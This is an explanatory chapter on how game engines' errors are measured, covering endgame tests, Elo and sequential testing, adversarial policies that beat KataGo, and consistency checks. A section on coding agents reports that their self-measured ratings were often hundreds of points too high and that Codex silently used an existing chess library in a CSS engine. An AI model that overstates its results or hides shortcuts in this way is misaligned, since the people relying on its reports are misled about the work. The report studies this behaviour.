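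Some of Stockfish's mistakes were elementary. With a queen and rook against a single pawn, it rarely threw away the win, but in 87% of the cases where it did, it could have attacked or captured a pawn that was already under threat. The pawn was under threat in only 57% of the positions that Stockfish played correctly. When Sadmine and colleagues retested four groups of positions with a search of 400 positions, both engines made far fewer mistakes.

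Players keep adding stones in Go, so its endings don't get simpler the way chess endings do. But near the end of a game, the open areas may be so well separated that play in one doesn't affect the others. A program can then solve each area separately and combine the results exactly. Husna and Müller used such a solver to test KataGo, the strongest free Go engine, on 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endings. In each problem, White can win by half a point, the smallest possible margin.

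KataGo's best network found a correct move in 58% of the problems, and in 74% with a small search. It scored over 99% on 371 easier positions made by removing parts of one of the problems. More search didn't reliably help with the hard ones. One of them has a single winning move, which KataGo still hadn't chosen after 200,000 steps of search. It gave White about a one in three chance of winning, although White could force a win.

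*Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) describes a match from 120 positions that White could win. The exact solver won all 120 as White. KataGo, playing White against the solver, won 109 and lost 11.

### Short rules that are hard to learn

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, tested programs that learn as AlphaZero does, by playing against themselves. They used games such as Nim, in which both players always have the same moves available. A program can teach itself chess this way, but these programs struggled with Nim once there were more than a few piles, even though Nim has a short rule for correct play.

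Nim is difficult for neural networks because two nearly identical positions can have opposite values. Bouton's rule depends on whether each column of binary digits has an even number of ones, and adding one counter to one pile can change that. Neural networks learn most easily when similar positions have similar values, as they often do in chess, where an extra rook is usually an advantage wherever it stands. Zhou and Riis also found chess positions that depend on this sort of odd-or-even question, and Leela had difficulty with them.

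A network can represent the rule for correct play in Nim. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes networks whose weights were set directly instead of trained. The one for Nim was a circuit that computed the rule, and it played every position correctly. The difficulty must therefore be in finding the rule through self-play.

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) looked at how this learning goes wrong in Chomp and Connect Four. On square Chomp boards, their program matched an exact solver on every winning turn of the sample games. It matched the solver only 61% of the time on a 9-by-10 board and 47% on a 10-by-11 board, and its first move was wrong in all 60 games on each. The program may have found the copying strategy that wins on square boards, or something like it, but a few sample games aren't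 enough to confirm it.

They then trained another version with help from the solver's answers. On the 10-by-11 board it played 60 games without a mistake, but from positions reached by random moves it was right in only 29 of 35. Like a weak solution, it covered the positions its own play led to and was less reliable elsewhere. Zhou and Riis call a program of this kind a champion and reserve "expert" for one that plays correctly from any position.

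In Connect Four, the self-taught program matched the solver on 78.5% of its moves, but never for a whole game. It played correctly more often than that, because the solver scored faster wins higher, so a slower winning move counted as a miss. In 14% of the positions that were lost for the player to move, that player went on to win. The program learns from game results, so in those cases it was learning to rate a lost position as good.

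A program can also play correctly while evaluating positions wrongly. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports that AlphaZero learned to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but its estimates of who would win were often inaccurate. The experimenters checked these estimates against the true value of every legal position. In one example, AlphaZero chose a winning move but predicted a loss. Whether it passed a test would therefore depend on whether the tester marked its moves or its evaluations.

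### Language models on solved games

Language models have an advantage over self-taught programs at Nim, because their training text can include the rule for perfect play. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had nine models play 100 games each of tic-tac-toe and Nim against a perfect opponent, and graded every move where a wrong choice was possible. In their version of Nim, whoever takes the last counter loses, and the player who moves second can force a win.

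| Model | Correct moves at tic-tac-toe | Nim games won from the winning side | Connect Four games won against a search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 44 of 50 | not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 50 of 50 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 50 of 50 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 50 of 50 | 0 of 10 |

The models played Nim better than tic-tac-toe, even though a child can master tic-tac-toe. Rada and Lisý suggest that applying a known formula is easier for the models than tracking threats on a board. Nim is thus hard for one kind of program and easy for another, and a tester can learn little about the game itself from either result.

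Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe to test whether the models only remembered positions from their training text. In one version, the players take turns claiming numbers from 6 to 14, and the first to hold three that add up to 30 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe on a magic square. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a smaller model, mentioned tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its reasoning summaries for this version but chose a correct move 99% of the time, compared with 96% in the ordinary game. When the same game was presented as a story about jumping across a river, its score fell to 70%. Memory can't explain the 99% score, but the drop to 70% suggests that the model's skill still depended on the wording.

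For Connect Four, Rada and Lisý reported only who won, because they considered exact marking too hard. The first player can force a win, and each of the three models moved first in five of its ten games. The models won none of these fifteen games, so they made at least one mistake in each. Their opponent was a search program that sometimes makes mistakes too. Newer models may do better.

A solver would have shown where the mistakes were. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) uses one to score each move a language model makes in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four.

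Game results can also overstate how well a program plays. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained a small language model on a game simple enough for a computer to solve completely. The model drew all 16 games against a commercial model from a leading lab, but only 77% of its moves across its completed games were correct.

### From endings to whole games

With a modest search, Leela makes about one mistake in 30,000 four-piece positions. It is unclear what this implies about its play in a 25-piece middlegame, where nobody can count the mistakes.

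Endgame results probably carry over to some extent to positions with more pieces. Anderson and colleagues found that people with higher ratings made fewer mistakes in endings, even though the ratings came from whole games, most of which were presumably decided with many more pieces on the board. Leela also uses the same network and search throughout the game, so if it can miss a win with four pieces, it probably misses some with 25, when there are more moves to consider and the end of the game is further away.

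Direct evidence shows that engines also make mistakes in positions with more pieces. A forced checkmate proves that a position is won, however many pieces there are. Plaskett's puzzle contains such a win, but when Maharaj and colleagues tested Leela on it, Leela put the winning side's chances at only about 6%. Another sign of mistakes, noted by Haque and colleagues, is that both White and Black win games when engines play against themselves, whereas perfect players would get the same result every time.

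This argument also gives a minimum number of mistakes. Suppose an engine plays 1,000 games against itself from the usual starting position, and White wins 200, Black wins 50 and 750 are drawn. Whatever the value of the starting position, at most 750 of the games ended with the right result, so at least 250 contain a mistake. The true number could be much higher, since two mistakes can cancel out, and the argument doesn't identify any of them.

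The rate of mistakes in positions with more pieces is much harder to infer than their existence. Leela's error rate with 400 simulations rose 25-fold from four pieces to five. If it rose by the same factor with every further piece, Leela would go wrong in about 2% of positions with six pieces, more than half with seven and over 100% with eight, which is impossible. Haque also chose the five-piece ending partly because it contains difficult positions, so some of the increase reflects that choice rather than the extra piece.

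Without search, Stockfish made fewer mistakes than Leela in endings with a queen and rook against a pawn, but more in endings with a bishop and knight against a pawn. If replacing two pieces can reverse the engines' ranking, results from five-piece endings are a poor guide to which engine is better with 25 pieces on the board.

The choice of positions can push an estimate in either direction. A table includes every legal position, most of which no sensible game would reach, while the Go problems came from a book and had been picked for their difficulty. Training also matters. Haque sorted positions by the number of moves to the decisive result, and Leela's network made more mistakes at distances with few positions. She suspected that its training had included fewer examples of them. A network trained on whole games gets many middlegame positions but may get relatively few from some of these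 endings, so its error rate could be higher there than in the middlegame.

The formula that fits human blunders does not solve these problems, because it predicts the error rate from the share of legal moves that are mistakes. To find that share for a typical middlegame position, somebody would have to know which moves are mistakes.

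## Match results and ratings

Anyone who knows the rules can tell who won a game, even though nobody can count an engine's mistakes in a 25-piece middlegame. A tester can therefore have two programs play a few hundred games and get results that don't depend on an expert's opinion or a reference engine. Judging the moves from those results is harder.

### From results to ratings

The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players, turns results into numbers whose differences predict scores. Let $s$ be the share of the points that one player takes from another, with a draw as half a point. In the form Acher and Jézéquel use, the difference between their ratings is

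$$\Delta=-400\log_{10}\left(\frac1s-1\right)$$

An even score gives a difference of 0. A player who is 100 points stronger should score about 64%, and one who is 400 points stronger should take ten points out of eleven. If the players meet in $N$ games, the estimate has a standard error of about

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10\,\sqrt{N\,s(1-s)}}$$

Suppose an engine wins 75 games out of 100 and loses the other 25. Its score $s$ is 0.75, so $1/s-1$ is one third, whose base-10 logarithm is −0.477. Multiplying by −400 gives an estimated advantage of 191 points. The standard error is about 40 points, so the true difference could easily be between 110 and 270. Halving the error takes four times as many games.

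This formula for the error treats every game as a win or a loss. Draws make the results vary less, so if the engine reached the same 75% with 50 wins and 50 draws, the standard error would be only 23 points. If it won all 100 games, the first formula would give an infinite rating difference, and the tester would know only that the gap is large.

### How engine developers test a change

Many changes to a strong engine raise its rating by only a point or two. If no games are drawn, measuring a two-point gain with a standard error of one point takes about 120,000 games. Developers don't want to play that many games to test a plainly bad change, so they stop the match between the old and new versions once the result is clear. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, an engine developer's guide, calls this the state-of-the-art method.

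An ordinary statistical test fixes the number of games in advance. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* quotes the statistician Abraham Wald, who described such a test as a rule that accepts or rejects a hypothesis for each possible sample of a given size. In a sequential test, the size is open:

1. The developers choose two hypotheses, for example that the change is worth 0 points and that it is worth 5.
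2. After each game, they work out how many times likelier the result is under the second hypothesis than under the first, and add the logarithm of that ratio to a running total.
3. They accept the change if the total reaches +2.94, reject it if the total reaches −2.94, and otherwise play on.

The limit of 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 19. With this limit, a worthless change passes about 5% of the time, and a change worth 5 points fails about 5% of the time.

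Each game adds very little evidence. An advantage of 5 points means an expected score of 50.7%, so without draws a win adds about 0.014 to the total and a loss subtracts slightly more. Even a version that won every game would need just over 200 wins to pass. Larry Kaufman tested the engine Komodo searching eight plies ahead against Komodo searching seven, and the test stopped only after 149 wins, 94 draws and 30 losses, a score more than ten standard errors above even. As Gary Linscott pointed out to him in *sprt and margin of error*, he had used limits that Stockfish's developers chose for small improvements.

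A reply to Grant's *A question about SPRT* explains that changes whose value lies between the two hypotheses also tend to take more games, because the test only compares those two. In *SPRT questions*, Blass posted an example from Stockfish's testing system with 38,339 wins, 37,483 losses and 157,885 draws. The hypotheses were 0 and 4.5 points on an older scale, on which 4.5 points came to about 2.4 ordinary Elo points with that many draws. The measured gain was 1.3 Elo points, with a standard error of 0.4, almost exactly halfway between the hypotheses. The new version was almost certainly better, but after 233,707 games the total stood at 0.72 and the test had not reached a decision.

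With Blass's limits, a change that makes the engine one point weaker would pass about once in 200 tests.

Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* describes how the project now runs these tests. The two versions play each opening twice, with colours exchanged, and the new version scores between 0 and 2 points for the pair. If the opening is so good for White that White wins both games, the pair ends 1–1. Scoring the games as a pair removes the noise that these two decisive results would add if counted separately. The system also checks for contributing computers whose results differ suspiciously from the rest.

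The Stockfish project reports that version 17 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 16 and won up to 4.5 times as many game pairs as it lost. A gain of 46 points corresponds to a score of about 57%.

### What a rating leaves out

Match results determine only the differences between ratings. If FIDE added 500 points to every player's rating, the predicted results would stay the same. A rating of 1800 among people is therefore not the same as 1800 on a list of engines, although both lists use the same units. An 1800 that a programmer gets from private games against Stockfish need not match either one.

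A result also covers the whole game, so a loss from a drawn position doesn't show which move was the mistake. The winner may have made several mistakes that the opponent didn't exploit.

Perfect players can have different ratings, so we cannot measure how far an engine is from perfect play by estimating a perfect player's rating and subtracting the engine's. Two of Gévay and Danner's programs for Nine Men's Morris never made a mistake, but one won 57% of its games against a weak opponent and the other won 17% against the same opponent. They drew the rest. These results put the first program 225 rating points above that opponent and the second only 60. A rating measures how often a player beats particular opponents, which depends partly on how well it provokes their mistakes.

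### Draws and the value of chess

In Blass's example, 68% of the games were drawn. The best engines now draw nearly all their games from the usual starting position when given time to calculate, so testers often use openings that favour one side to get fewer draws.

These draws are evidence that chess is a draw with correct play. If White could force a win from the start, engines that drew 98 games out of 100 would have made a mistake as White in every one of those draws. Stronger engines should make fewer such mistakes, so White should win more often as engines improve. Instead, draws have become more common. This is better evidence than the championship match that Shannon cited, because engines make far fewer mistakes than people.

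Draws between engines still don't prove that chess is a draw with correct play. Engines learn from similar games and use similar methods, so they may all miss the same win. For over a century, masters wrongly believed that a knight could draw against two bishops, and a long run of draws between players who shared that belief would not have shown that the ending was drawn. If White could win from the starting position only by a two-hundred-move plan that no engine could find, match results would look much as they do now.

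The draws also do not show that engines play perfectly. The starting position may be so safely drawn that engines seldom have to find a difficult move. Suppose a perfect player won two games out of 100 against an engine and drew the rest. It would score 51% and be rated only 7 points higher. The engine could have nearly the highest rating possible against that opponent and still make serious mistakes in positions that their games never reached.

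### Players who beat each other in a circle

Ratings place all players on a single scale. If A has a higher rating than B, and B has a higher rating than C, the formula predicts that A will beat C more easily than A beats B. That prediction can fail when players beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Suppose three programs play each other equally often, and each beats the next in the circle 90% of the time. All three score 50% overall and get the same rating, so the formula predicts an even score in every match, although one program wins 90% of the games.

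Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that such circles matter less among strong players, so that games like Go come closer to a single ranking as skill increases. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found an exception in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained a program that beats KataGo, a Go engine that beats human professionals, but most amateurs can beat the new program.

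The program, which they called an adversary, also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman engines that it had never trained against. Wang pointed out that a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would deserve to rank in the world's top 250, but the adversary loses to Wang, a self-described weak amateur.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

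KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chances, and a search then refines its suggestions. Programmers measure the size of the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits per move is already much stronger than the best human players.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. The adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and only from its own moves, since imitating KataGo was not the goal. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but had no access to its weights. During a game, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

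A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this rule. It reached positions where it was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go but KataGo, playing without search, passed anyway. The adversary then passed too, and it won 99.9% of its games this way. Wang and colleagues therefore stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the outcome, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

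They repeated the training against the corrected KataGo and got a very different attack. In Go, a connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the whole ring. This worked against the original KataGo as well:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
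|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Extra search helps, but it isn't a practical defence because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before it lost the ring.

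People can copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat almost anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several leading Go engines.

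### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

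*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, after another year of training on an expanded set of positions. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third was a Go program that used a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and some people suspected that this made rings hard to recognise. A transformer can relate distant points directly. The transformer program won two of three games against professionals.

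New attackers beat all three, even with 65,536 visits per move for the defending program:

| Defence | Won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| training on ring positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| transformer network | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier attacker. A new attacker won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, training against known attacks gave little protection against variants that people find no harder to handle.

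Another attacker, trained against KataGo's network of December 2023, found a trick that doesn't involve a ring of stones. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbade the capture. The trick worked in 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, and less often when it searched more.

AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that the transformer networks KataGo released in 2026 give significantly stronger analysis and misread complicated fights less often. Whether they would resist a new attacker is still unknown, because the newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. Stronger play doesn't establish resistance, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer also played at a professional level and lost to ring attacks.

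Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, starting each game with two extra stones. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that this handicap gave him a 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game, and that he won it by avoiding fights and securing territory. He had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. KataGo probably began in a lost position, so its defeats don't show that it made any mistakes. It had almost certainly made a serious mistake, however, when it lost a ring of stones after starting even and estimating its own chance of winning at 99%.

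### Why the rating missed the flaw

A rating averages over the games that people or programs happen to play, and large rings are rare in ordinary Go. Suppose that once in 10,000 games, KataGo misjudges a ring and loses a game it otherwise had an even chance of winning. Its score falls by 0.005 percentage points, which lowers its rating by about 0.03 points. Without draws, a tester would need about 400 million games to distinguish that drop from zero. But an opponent who knows how to create the ring can do so in nearly every game.

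Training was also unlikely to expose the flaw, because KataGo learned from games against a player that shared it. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggested that the network might count the empty points next to a group by passing totals from stone to neighbouring stone. This method is right in over 99.9% of cases, so training does little to favour a more complicated one. When the stones form a ring, though, a total can travel back to where it began, and the network may then count the same points twice.

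He was only a little over 70% confident in the general explanation, which combined the convolutional design with the shortage of examples. The transformer also lost, which makes the convolutional design less likely to be the main cause. In a later comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of Tseng and colleagues' work, he gave more weight to the shortage. Rings vary in size, in the space they enclose and in the state of the groups inside and outside them, so the number of combinations is enormous. Self-play explores ordinary fights fairly well but seldom reaches these combinations. A defender has to cover all of them, because an attacker needs to find only one that KataGo misjudges.

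He offered a similar explanation for the two stones that KataGo gave away. The exact form of the repetition rule almost never affects which move is correct, and the network's predictions in those positions did not change when he changed the rule.

KataGo's rating was therefore a fair summary of its results against ordinary opponents. It did not measure KataGo's exploitability, which is the most that any opponent can gain against it beyond the game value. A perfect player's exploitability is zero. Nobody can compute an engine's exploitability in a game as large as Go, but a successful attack sets a lower bound on it. If every attack fails, the engine may be safe, or the attackers may have missed a weakness.

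### Thirty-four engines that rated themselves

A program's rating can also be misleading because somebody measured it badly. Acher and Jézéquel's experiment with coding agents has many examples. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs programs and acts on the results. Between February and April 2026, Acher asked two of them, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write chess engines in languages from Python and Rust to COBOL, the typesetting language TeX and Brainfuck, which has only eight commands.

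Most sessions began with one short request. Acher installed missing tools, reported errors and asked for stronger play, but left the choice of chess algorithms to the agent. He usually stopped when the engine played legal games, had a measured rating and was no longer improving.

The agents produced 34 engines, 29 of them from scratch. Of the other five, two were translations of an existing Java engine, one used a language that the agent designed for the purpose, one stayed very weak, and one came from close collaboration with a human expert. The agents produced at least one working engine in each of the 17 languages. Claude Code's Brainfuck engine is a 5.6-megabyte program that looks three plies ahead.

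The agents tested their work without waiting for instructions. They included move-generation counts with 26 engines and arranged matches against Stockfish for 30. In at least half the sessions, the first match came in response to the first prompt. For 15 engines, the agents also wrote their own programs to calculate Elo ratings.

Acher and Jézéquel then measured the engines again under equal conditions. Each engine that could take part played the same five opponents, with two minutes per side plus one second per move. The opponents were Rustic (rated 1820), Asymptote (rated 2150), and Stockfish at three reduced levels. About a dozen engines had results too lopsided for a useful estimate, so Acher and Jézéquel also had the engines play each other and fitted one set of ratings to all the games.

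Of the 23 engines with both a claimed and an external rating, 15 had claims between 200 and 1,100 points too high, and only three had claims that were too low. These seven show the range:

| Engine | Agent's claim | External rating | Claim too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly (Codex) | 2481 | 1403 ± 196 | 1,078 |
| C (Claude Code) | 1997 | 1440 ± 193 | 557 |
| C++ (Codex) | 2087 | 1709 ± 111 | 378 |
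| Rust (Codex) | 2043 | 1723 ± 103 | 320 |
| Java (Claude Code) | 2212 | 2096 ± 132 | 116 |
| Rust, second attempt (Claude Code) | 1879 | 1989 ± 105 | −110 |
| Ruby (Codex) | 920 | 1346 ± 72 | −426 |

Acher and Jézéquel identify three causes. Stockfish has a setting that limits its strength to a chosen Elo rating, but on their hardware it played at about 2050 when set to 2400 and at about 2150 when set to 2600. An engine that scored about evenly against the 2400 setting therefore seemed about 350 points stronger than it was. Most agents also allowed only 50 to 200 milliseconds per move, which favours engines with a shallow, fixed search. They typically played only 10 to 30 games against each opponent, then reported the result as if it were exact.

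Small samples alone would produce errors in both directions, so they can't explain why most claims were too high. To find out how much of the error was luck, Acher and Jézéquel repeated the agents' own procedures for 11 engines, playing 953 games in all. Nine of the new ratings came within 150 points of the original claims. The repeated ratings averaged 348 points above the external ones, so most of the error came from the procedures.

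The agents used these numbers to decide which changes to keep and when to stop. Codex's C engine reached a claimed rating of between 1670 and 1972 after only four prompts, and the session ended there. Its external rating is about 1400. In a follow-up, Acher and Jézéquel restarted work on Claude Code's C engine with the same model but had it measure progress against two properly calibrated opponents. The engine's rating rose from 1415 to 1798 on their combined scale, at a cost of about $30. This was a single run, and it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better measurement and how much from additional work.

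Even an accurate rating depends on a program's speed as well as its choice of moves, because a faster program searches further in the same time. The two translations of the Java engine started from the same design, but the Rust version reached 1922 and the COBOL version reached 1404. One of the TeX engines played legal chess but took more than 30 seconds per move, so it lost its games on time regardless of how good its moves were.

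Match results also can't show whether an agent did the work it was asked to do. When Acher asked for a chess engine in CSS, a language for styling web pages, Codex's early drafts silently called an existing Python chess library for the rules and legal moves, and used CSS only to draw the board. Codex's first Rust engine also used a library to represent the board and generate moves, so Codex wrote only the search and evaluation. This was less deceptive, since Rust programmers routinely use libraries and the code listed this one openly, but it defeated the purpose of the experiment. By contrast, when Acher asked whether the chess logic of a Brainfuck engine could be written in Python instead, Claude Code argued for keeping every chess decision in Brainfuck, despite the drawbacks.

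The Rust engine's external rating of 1723 was higher than those of most engines the agents had written from scratch. It played legal chess and won games, so its results did not reveal that it used an imported chess library. Acher and Jézéquel found the library by searching the code for such imports.

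## Checks that do not need the right answer

An engine that mishandles castling can still win most of its games, so programmers use a separate, exact test of whether it follows the rules. They have no exact test of how well it plays, but they can check whether its answers to related questions are consistent. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

### Counting every line of play

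Programmers test a program's rules mainly with perft, in which they count the possible lines of play to a given depth and compare the total with published figures. Chess Programming Wiki's *Perft Results* gives 8,902 lines of three plies from the starting position and 119,060,324 of six. Nobody can castle before the seventh ply or promote a pawn before the ninth, and there are 2.4 trillion lines of nine plies. A faulty promotion rule therefore doesn't affect any shorter count from the starting position. To catch such faults sooner, programmers also count from positions with many unusual moves. In one of them, nicknamed Kiwipete, White has 48 legal moves, including two ways to castle, and promotions appear within four plies.

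If the total is wrong, the programmer can trace the bug down the tree, as Chess Programming Wiki's *Perft* explains. The program prints a count for each first move, and the programmer compares these with the counts from a trusted program. The programmer then plays a move whose counts differ and repeats the comparison one ply shallower, until they reach a position where the program generates the wrong moves. Finding an error among 119 million lines takes at most six comparisons.

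The published figures can be wrong too. One test position exposed bugs in engines that were several years old, but the wiki gave wrong counts for it until Steven Edwards supplied new ones in 2015. The counts from the starting position are more reliable because different people have repeated them. OEIS's *Number of possible chess games at the end of the n-th ply*, in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, credits Paul Byrne with the 13-ply count of about $2\times10^{18}$ in 2011, which Edwards verified the next year.

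A correct total doesn't quite prove that a program follows the rules, because two errors may cancel, such as leaving out a legal move and adding an illegal one. Perft also ignores draws by repetition. According to *Statistics on chess games*, the automatic repetition rule can end a game after 16 plies, which removes 1,310,720 lines from the number of possible games at ply 17. Perft counts those lines anyway, so a program with no repetition rule would pass. In *Metamorphic Testing of an Artificially Intelligent Chess Game*, Liaqat, Sindhu and Siddiqui (2020) put errors into an open-source engine. They found 71% of the errors, including some that perft missed, by checking relations between the engine's answers.

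Perft doesn't test the quality of play at all. Shannon's player that picks a legal move at random would pass.

The wiki also lists a position alongside its mirror image, with Black and White swapped. The counts for both are 6, 264, 9,467 and so on. A programmer without the published figures could still have the program count the lines from each position, and if the totals differed, the program would have a bug.

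### Relations between answers

Testers can use the same idea for questions that are much harder than counting moves. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, define a consistency check by two relations, $P$ between questions and $Q$ between answers. Whenever questions $x_1,\dots,x_n$ satisfy $P$, their true answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ must satisfy $Q$:

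$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\Rightarrow\;Q(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

The tester picks questions that satisfy $P$, gives them to the program, and checks whether its answers satisfy $Q$. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the second forecast is 40%, you can tell before the tournament starts that at least one of the two is wrong. Software testers have called this metamorphic testing since the late 1990s and use it for programs Weyuker would have called non-testable.

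In chess, the most widely applicable relation comes from swapping the colours. Swapping a position $p$ gives a position $p^*$ in which the rows are in reverse order, every piece has changed colour, the other player is to move, and the players' castling rights are exchanged.

Suppose White has a king on b6 and a rook on h1, Black has a king on b8, and it is White's turn. White checkmates by moving the rook to h8, so the game value is +1. In the swapped position, Black has a king on b3 and a rook on h8, White has a king on b1, and it is Black's turn. Black checkmates by moving the rook to h1, so the value is −1.

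The value always changes sign like this. It does so in finished games, because a win for White becomes a win for Black. If it also does so in every position one move later, then for a position with White to move,

$$V(p^*)=\min_m V(p_m^*)=\min_m\bigl(-V(p_m)\bigr)=-\max_m V(p_m)=-V(p)$$

and the same works with Black to move. By backward induction, the relation holds for every position, including those whose value nobody knows.

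An engine that evaluates positions from White's point of view should therefore give $p$ and $p^*$ opposite numbers. In an example from *Beyond Accuracy*, Stockfish gives a middlegame position +25 centipawns and the swapped position −25. If it had given the second position −60, it would in effect have evaluated the same position as both +25 and +60. Some engines, including Leela Chess Zero, report evaluations from the point of view of the player to move, so their two numbers should be equal. A tester who mixes up the conventions will find false failures in nearly every position.

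### Four checks on Leela Chess Zero

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela with 400 simulations per evaluation, enough for it to play better than any person. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They used four checks:

- **Colour swap.** The evaluation should not change for the player to move.
- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change who stands better or by how much.
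- **Recommended move.** The evaluation should stay about the same after the move Leela considers best.
- **Rotation and reflection.** Without pawns or castling, the board has no forward direction, so turning or reflecting it should make no difference.

For the first three checks, they took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. For the last, they generated 200,000 random positions in which both sides had the same four pieces. They compared seven rotated or reflected versions of each and recorded the largest difference, so this check had more chances to fail than the others.

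| Check | Differences above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colour swap | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A difference of 0.5 is large: it means that Leela's expected score, counting a draw as half a point, changed by 25 percentage points. This happened in about 180 of the 200,000 rotated positions and 120 of the 400,000 with recommended moves.

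Some of these failures could lose a game. In one position from a master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to zero, because the move let White attack the king with a chance of checkmate. Leela's own second evaluation was enough to identify the blunder without an outside expert.

More search made Leela more consistent. With no search, playing its recommended move changed its evaluation by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of cases, compared with 0.2% at 400 simulations and 0.03% at 3,200. But as with the attacks on Go programs, an average over ordinary positions understated the failures that deliberate attempts could find. Fluri and colleagues started with 1,000 random positions, kept those that Leela evaluated most differently after the board was rotated 180 degrees, and repeatedly combined and altered them.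 With 1,600 simulations per evaluation, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 0.05% of random positions, compared with between 0.2% and 0.5% in three runs of this directed search.

### Stockfish and the order of moves

*Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García, 2023) applied similar checks to Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions. It found notable deviations for every relation tried, and showed that its tool also worked on the engines Komodo, Houdini and Gull.

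One of their relations was that replacing a piece with a better one should not make a player's position worse. This has exceptions, even though a queen can make every move a rook can. Suppose White has a king on c5 and a rook on b6, and Black has only a king on a8, with Black to move. Black must move the king to a7, and White wins. If the rook were a queen, Black would have no legal move and would not be in check, so the game would be a draw by stalemate. An engine that prefers the rook here is right, even though it violates the relation.

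Testers also have to decide how much disagreement to allow. Méndez and colleagues counted two evaluations $x$ and $y$ as inconsistent only if they differed by too much both in centipawns and in proportion:

$$|x-y|>\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|x-y|}{|x|+|y|}>\delta$$

With the commonly used limits $\varepsilon=25$ and $\delta=0.25$, evaluations of 50 and 150 fail because the ratio is 0.5. Evaluations of 1,000 and 1,100, which both mean that the player is winning easily, pass because the ratio is about 0.05.

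Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated the work and got nearly the same results. With a search of ten plies, 31% of colour-swapped pairs failed under the strictest limits and 10% under the loosest. But they doubted that the results mattered. They interviewed four titled players, two of them grandmasters, and all four considered ten plies too shallow for any purpose. Also, many of the positions were random arrangements, endgames or checkmate problems.

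The researchers expected deeper searches to remove the mismatches, but on the original collection, colour-swap failures rose by an average of 6.9 percentage points across the various limits. Depth helped only with realistic positions. On about 600 positions from real games, searching 20 plies instead of 10 cut these failures by an average of 7.7 percentage points. The researchers then reflected 21,000 positions from Lichess games left to right and searched 20 plies. On average, 3.4% failed, and hardly any did when the limit was more than 30 centipawns.

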